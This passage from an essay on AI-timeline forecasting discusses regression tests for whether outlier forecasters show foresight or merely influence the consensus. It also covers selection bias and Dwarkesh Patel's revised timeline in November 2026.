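**Foresight.** Once the questions resolve, the outcome *y* can separate useful leadership from mere popularity. The consensus error splits into two parts:

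*y* − *c*₁ = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) + (*y* − *c*₂)

Regressing each part on the gap gives two slopes, the first of which is *b*. They add up to λ, the outlier's weight in the encompassing regression. If *b* is 0.3 and λ turns out to be 0.5, the outlier had useful information and the consensus should have moved further. If λ is zero, the consensus followed the outlier for no good reason. We can't estimate λ from timelines yet because their outcomes aren't known, but we can estimate it from the same person's benchmark forecasts.

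**Influence.** A panel such as LEAP could measure influence directly by showing the outlier's forecast and reasons to a random half of its members and comparing how far each half moves. Forecasters clearly do influence one another. Lifland says that his move to 2035 in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. If the people who influenced these forecasts then cite the shifts as independent support, they are counting their own opinion twice.

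Using forecasts from the same day helps to rule out shared news. The analyst can also add the previous change in the consensus and recent benchmark gains to the regression. If *b* then falls to zero, the outlier's forecast contained no information beyond momentum and public news.

The outliers also have to be chosen at the start of each period, before the consensus moves. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' date moved 12 years towards Kokotajlo's, closing about 40% of the gap. But in 2018 his median was 2070, later than the researchers' 2061, so he would have counted as mildly sceptical then. Choosing him as the leader because the consensus later moved his way would mean picking a winner after the fact, which can make luck look like skill.

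There are still far too few surveys for this test. If the correlation between the gap and the next change were 0.3, an analyst would need about 85 independent intervals for an 80% chance of detecting it. A monthly panel asking the same question each time would take seven years to provide that many.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel's revision in November 2026 looks like a sceptic adopting the view of people who expect rapid AI progress. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

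Patel was sceptical only compared with people like Kokotajlo. His earlier view probably implied a date in the 2030s, well before the LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI, so his revision took him further from that consensus. He also described slightly different milestones before and after his revision, and did not give the probabilities needed for a movement test.

All three explanations for the outliers' apparent lead could apply to Patel. The bulls may have understood sooner where AI was heading. He had interviewed several of them, including Amodei, so they may have influenced him. He also published his revision three days after Lifland and colleagues announced theirs, when many people were reacting to the same events. His stated reason suggests he was responding to shared news, but someone who has heard the bulls' arguments for years may interpret that news differently.

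Forecasters who publicly change their minds are also a biased sample. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasters who saw the same news and kept their dates had less reason to write about it and were less likely to make headlines. Two weeks after Patel's post, for example, Erdil still gave 2040 as his median for full automation.
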